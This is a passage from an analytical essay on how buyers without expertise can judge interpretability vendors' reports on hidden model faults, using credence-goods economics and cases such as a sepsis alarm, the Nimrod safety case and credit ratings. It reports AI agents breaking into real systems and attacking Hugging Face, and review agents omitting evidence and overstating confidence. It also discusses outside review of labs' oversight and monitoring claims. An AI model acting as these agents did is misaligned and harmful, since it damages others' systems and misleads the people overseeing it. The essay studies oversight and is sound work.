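The clinic company can still meet the condition for the medical director's worry about halting English, because pairs of messages would reveal the fault and the company could then switch the model off. It doesn't need to know anything about autoencoders to do this, but it does need to remember how to write the pairs. It has no such test for a hidden loyalty, so somebody outside the company would have to keep the skill and examine the model before patients came to harm.

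Skills that the company must keep need practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator. She warned against making the real system fail more often for practice, because operators would stop trusting it. The clinic company's engineers could spend a day every few months looking for planted faults in a spare copy of the model, using only their own tests. If they find fewer each time, the company will know it is losing the skill while some employees still remember how to do the work.

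## Whether vendors and outside reviewers catch what the buyer cannot

The clinic company has no test of its own for a hidden loyalty, so it depends on outsiders to notice when a report about one is wrong. The vendor knows the tool best, but it makes its money from the reports.

Economists call a product like this a credence good, an idea Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Shoppers can judge the color of a shirt before they pay, and the taste of canned tuna once they open the can. But a patient whose surgeon has removed an appendix may never learn whether it was diseased. A clean report is similar, because the clinic company would probably see the same uneventful weeks whether the search was careless or thorough.

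### What keeps such sellers honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a simple model to describe the problem. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one, and only the seller can tell which. A minor treatment costs the seller c₁ and cures only the minor problem, while a major treatment costs c₂ and cures both. The seller can cheat by treating too little, treating too much, or charging for a treatment it never gave.

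If customers can at least see which treatment they received, the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one as long as both earn the same margin:

p₂ − c₂ = p₁ − c₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. Liability works differently. A seller that has to compensate customers whose problem remains can't profit from treating too little. Under the model's other assumptions, either condition is enough.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers. Holding sellers liable made a large difference, but letting buyers verify the treatment or letting sellers build a reputation helped little. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

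This is discouraging for the clinic company, because liability is where its protection is weakest. Goodfire's liability cap comes to $12,000 for a customer with one seat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a more thorough search would cost the vendor $500 per model and find every fault. Suppose also that 10 percent of models are faulty, the ordinary search misses 42 percent of faults, and a quarter of the missed faults lead to a successful claim for the full $12,000. The thorough search would then save the vendor

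0.10 × 0.42 × 0.25 × $12,000 = $126

per model, so fear of claims would not justify the $500. If each claim cost $1 million, the saving would be $10,500. A vendor may do the thorough search anyway, out of professional pride or to keep its best customers, but the contract gives it little reason to.

A vendor's reputation is little help when the faults its tool misses are seldom discovered. Expert customers could protect the clinic company to some extent, since a company that uses Silico to make models run faster will notice when the advice doesn't work. But their experience would not show how well the tool finds rare biases.

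A third safeguard is to separate diagnosis from treatment. In 2000, for example, South Korea stopped most doctors from selling the medicines they prescribed. A vendor that both finds and fixes faults lacks this safeguard. It is unlikely to earn the same margin on a subscription as on a seven-figure engagement with its researchers, so it would gain from finding faults that need expensive repairs. The clinic company couldn't afford those repairs, so a shallow search is probably the greater danger for a buyer of its size.

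Combining diagnosis and repair also has advantages. Darby and Karni pointed out that a mechanic who has taken a machine apart to find the problem can fix it more cheaply than a second mechanic could. In interpretability, a repair can also test the diagnosis. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data and code, described such a project in September 2026. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior in Ai2's models to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that preserved the broader gains from training. If changing the suspected examples removes the behavior, the diagnosis was probably right. Ai2's researchers could judge that themselves, and anyone else could examine the same materials. But a repair can only confirm a fault that somebody has found, so it cannot check a report of no faults.

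### Hospitals and the sepsis alarm

Hospitals have bought predictive models from vendors for years, and one outside test shows how much a vendor's figures can differ from what a customer experiences. Epic, a large American seller of electronic health records, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published their test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

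Wong and colleagues checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported. At the alarm setting they studied, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those alarms were correct.

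Doctors could also learn almost nothing when the model raised no alarm. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 percent of all stays and in 5.4 percent of stays without an alarm.

A later study from the same university suggests that part of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' suspicions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested the model using only information from before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect an infection. The model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it only 53 percent of the time. An interpretability agent that repeats the suspicions in a buyer's instructions could look skillful for the same reason.

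Epic did respond. STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2022 that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. So an outside check worked, but only after hospitals had widely used the model for years.

Michigan's test was unusually large, but a much smaller hospital could have seen the problem. With 2,000 stays a year and the same rate of sepsis, it would have about 133 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 33 percent to within about 8 points either way. Having somebody to do the analysis is harder than having enough cases.

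In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (*Health Affairs*, 2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues measured how many hospitals test the predictive models they use. Of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023, 65 percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those got models from the company that supplied their health records software. Among hospitals with models, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built some of their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. The hospitals that relied most on a vendor were therefore among the least likely to test its models. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and didn't measure how good the checks were, so actual testing may be worse than these figures suggest.

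The clinic company is like a small hospital that tests nothing, and it would learn as little from a vendor's success elsewhere as Michigan learned from Epic's figures. But hospitals can eventually compare the alarms with what happened to patients, just as banks learn which borrowers repaid. The clinic company can't make that comparison for a hidden loyalty.

### A safety case that nobody read

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to produce a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly.

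Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. The one BAE Systems prepared was "riddled with errors". The company had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and didn't tell its customer this at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. The ministry's project team had given its side of the work to a fairly junior person and, in Haddon-Cave's judgment, never acted as an intelligent customer. Many people involved also assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the exercise as paperwork.

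The ministry had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser. QinetiQ's staff did not read BAE Systems' reports and sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting, yet they still supported the sign-off. Their approval was worse than none because it gave the ministry a reason not to check for itself.

Much of this could happen with a packaged tool. The clinic company could hire a consultant who reads only the summary, and a model that has run for two years without complaints could easily gain a reputation for safety, as the Nimrod did.

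The ministry was better placed than the clinic company because it had access to engineers and aircrew who knew the aircraft. The contractor's failure was also partly a lack of effort, and an agent can repeat a search for the cost of the computing. But counting the open hazards didn't require an understanding of fuel systems. The medical director could similarly ask how many experiments the agent planned, how many it finished, and what happened to the rest. If the agent finished 12 of 30, the director can see without an expert that the search was incomplete.

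Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people who operate the equipment. If the clinic company did this, its medical director would write the argument for switching the model on, perhaps in two pages, and cite the vendor's report as one piece of evidence, which would make it harder to file the report unread.

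### Who pays for the rating

Investors who bought mortgage securities before 2008 could not inspect the thousands of home loans behind them. They relied on credit-rating agencies, which since the 1970s had taken most of their fees from the banks and companies that issued the securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) that Moody's gave its highest rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received this rating that year.

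A collapse in house prices can make an honest rating wrong, so those figures don't show how much of the error came from the fees. Better evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

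The clinic company resembles an investor in that it pays for a report on a model and relies on the answer. If it also shows the report to the clinics that buy its service, it is in the issuer's position, because it pays for the rating, wants a good one, and can choose the vendor. The clinics and their patients bear the risk, and they probably know even less about the tool than the company does.

A company can also order reports from several vendors and show its clinics only the best one. Suppose a model is faulty and each of three vendors has a 58 percent chance of finding the fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them gives a clean report, which the company can then show, is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80 percent. A company may do this without dishonest intent, by dropping a vendor whose alarms seemed excessive. The clinics can protect themselves by asking for every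 report the company ordered.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A few agencies dominated the ratings market, and many rules required investors to use their ratings, whereas nobody has to buy an interpretability report yet. A vendor paid by flat subscription also gains less from any single clean result than a rating agency gained from a large deal. That would change if hospitals began to demand such reports from their suppliers.

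In Gujarat, India, factories had long chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But the auditors came from the same profession and used the same instruments as before, so their incentives must explain much of the difference. An independent body could assign reviewers of interpretability reports in the same way.

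### What a competent reviewer adds

The best recent examples of expert review come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It has examined the arguments about its own safety made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the possible harm.

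Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

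A reviewer's reasons matter even to a manager who only wants to know whether to proceed, because a reviewer who agrees with the company now may disagree when something changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can cause harm only if it is capable of it, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. The company gives each of these an independent 10 percent chance, so it estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000. The reviewer gives the first a 1 percent chance and the other two 50 percent each, for an estimate of 1 in 400. Both would call the risk low. If the next model is certainly capable enough, the company's estimate rises to 1 percent and the reviewer's to 25 percent.

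The clinic company could benefit from a similar disagreement. A specialist might agree that the company can switch the model on, but only because a nurse confirms every ranking, and might give the interpretability report almost no weight. The company would then know that the report doesn't justify removing the nurse's check.

METR has also found errors that a reader of the finished document could not have seen. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

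By November, METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and much other unpublished data. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interpretability agent could hide a close result in the same way, by writing that the influence of grammar was "below the threshold" when it was only just below.

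Preparing for a reviewer can expose a mistake before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this AI-driven search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. The original mistake was in which transcripts the search covered, and that is the hardest kind of mistake for the clinic company to see in a clean report.

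Outside reviewers also use AI agents and have to catch the agents' mistakes. After AI agents from OpenAI attacked the software platform Hugging Face in 2026, researchers from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research used agents to help analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The researchers noticed the errors because they could check the transcripts, and they knew enough to ask for the missing data.

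### Limits of outside review

Jurkovic and colleagues based their "relatively lightweight" October review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, although it removed nothing and no conclusions changed. But in November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, so an outside review can become another credence good.

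Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. An accounting firm with such ties might have to decline an audit. These are reasonable objections to treating METR as a regulator. But METR has repeatedly published criticisms that Anthropic presumably would rather not have seen, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it receives.

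Even a fully independent reviewer would lack good methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no established methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An outsider who can spot a miscounted survey answer still can't certify that a model has no hidden loyalty. The clinic company should therefore expect a reviewer to be better at finding weak arguments than faults in the model. It would get more for its money by asking a narrow question, such as whether the agent's inputs included enough messages in halting English to support its conclusion.

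### The same platform with expert readers

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI began an arrangement with four outside organizations, including Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes it as independent evaluation of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, but Goodfire's part is closer to technical support. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and help with alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work" and welcomes the help.

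That is a weakness for someone who wants an independent verdict on OpenAI, but mostly a strength for someone who wants the findings to be right. If Goodfire's researchers report that a feature makes a model cheat, OpenAI's researchers can inspect the training data, repeat the experiment on an earlier version, or retrain the model and see whether the cheating stops. OpenAI also has an interpretability team that can reject a poor explanation. It gets the vendor's people along with the platform, although its own staff could presumably operate the platform themselves. The clinic company would use a similar product without the vendor's people or experts of its own to assess the results.

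The other three organizations have a clearer duty to the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, with findings to be shared with both OpenAI and the public. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

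NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who said OpenAI had promised more access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

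Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it may examine. It named Anthropic as an investor in a $50 million funding round, and The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's protocols for the program cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A small buyer gets no such protocol but can ask who owns a vendor before using its tool to choose between two developers' models.

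### A shared check for small buyers

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case of a buyer without experts relying on a packaged interpretability report and later learning whether it was right. Goodfire's methods succeeded in its project with Ai2, but Ai2 builds language models and employs people who can judge the results. The lack of published cases is weak evidence either for or against the tools, because Silico has been on sale only since April, a missed fault may look like ordinary bad luck, and a company that discovered one would have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet.

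Small buyers could produce the missing evidence together, for example by paying a specialist to recheck ten randomly chosen reports they have received, with access to the code and the models. If unjustified conclusions were as common as in the projects that Bai and colleagues examined, and the specialist caught problems at the same rate as the human experts in that study, the specialist would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one unjustified conclusion in the ten reports. A $40,000 bill split among 40 buyers would come to $1,000 each.

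Rechecking would be better at catching unsupported claims than missed faults. To test for missed faults, each buyer could plant a different fault in a spare copy of its own model and submit the copy as an ordinary job, so that the vendor could not tell which jobs were tests. If 29 buyers each planted one fault and the tool found them all, that would be enough to support a sensitivity of 90 percent, though some buyers would also have to submit sound models. Publishing the results would give the vendor a reputation to protect, even among customers who can't judge an individual report.
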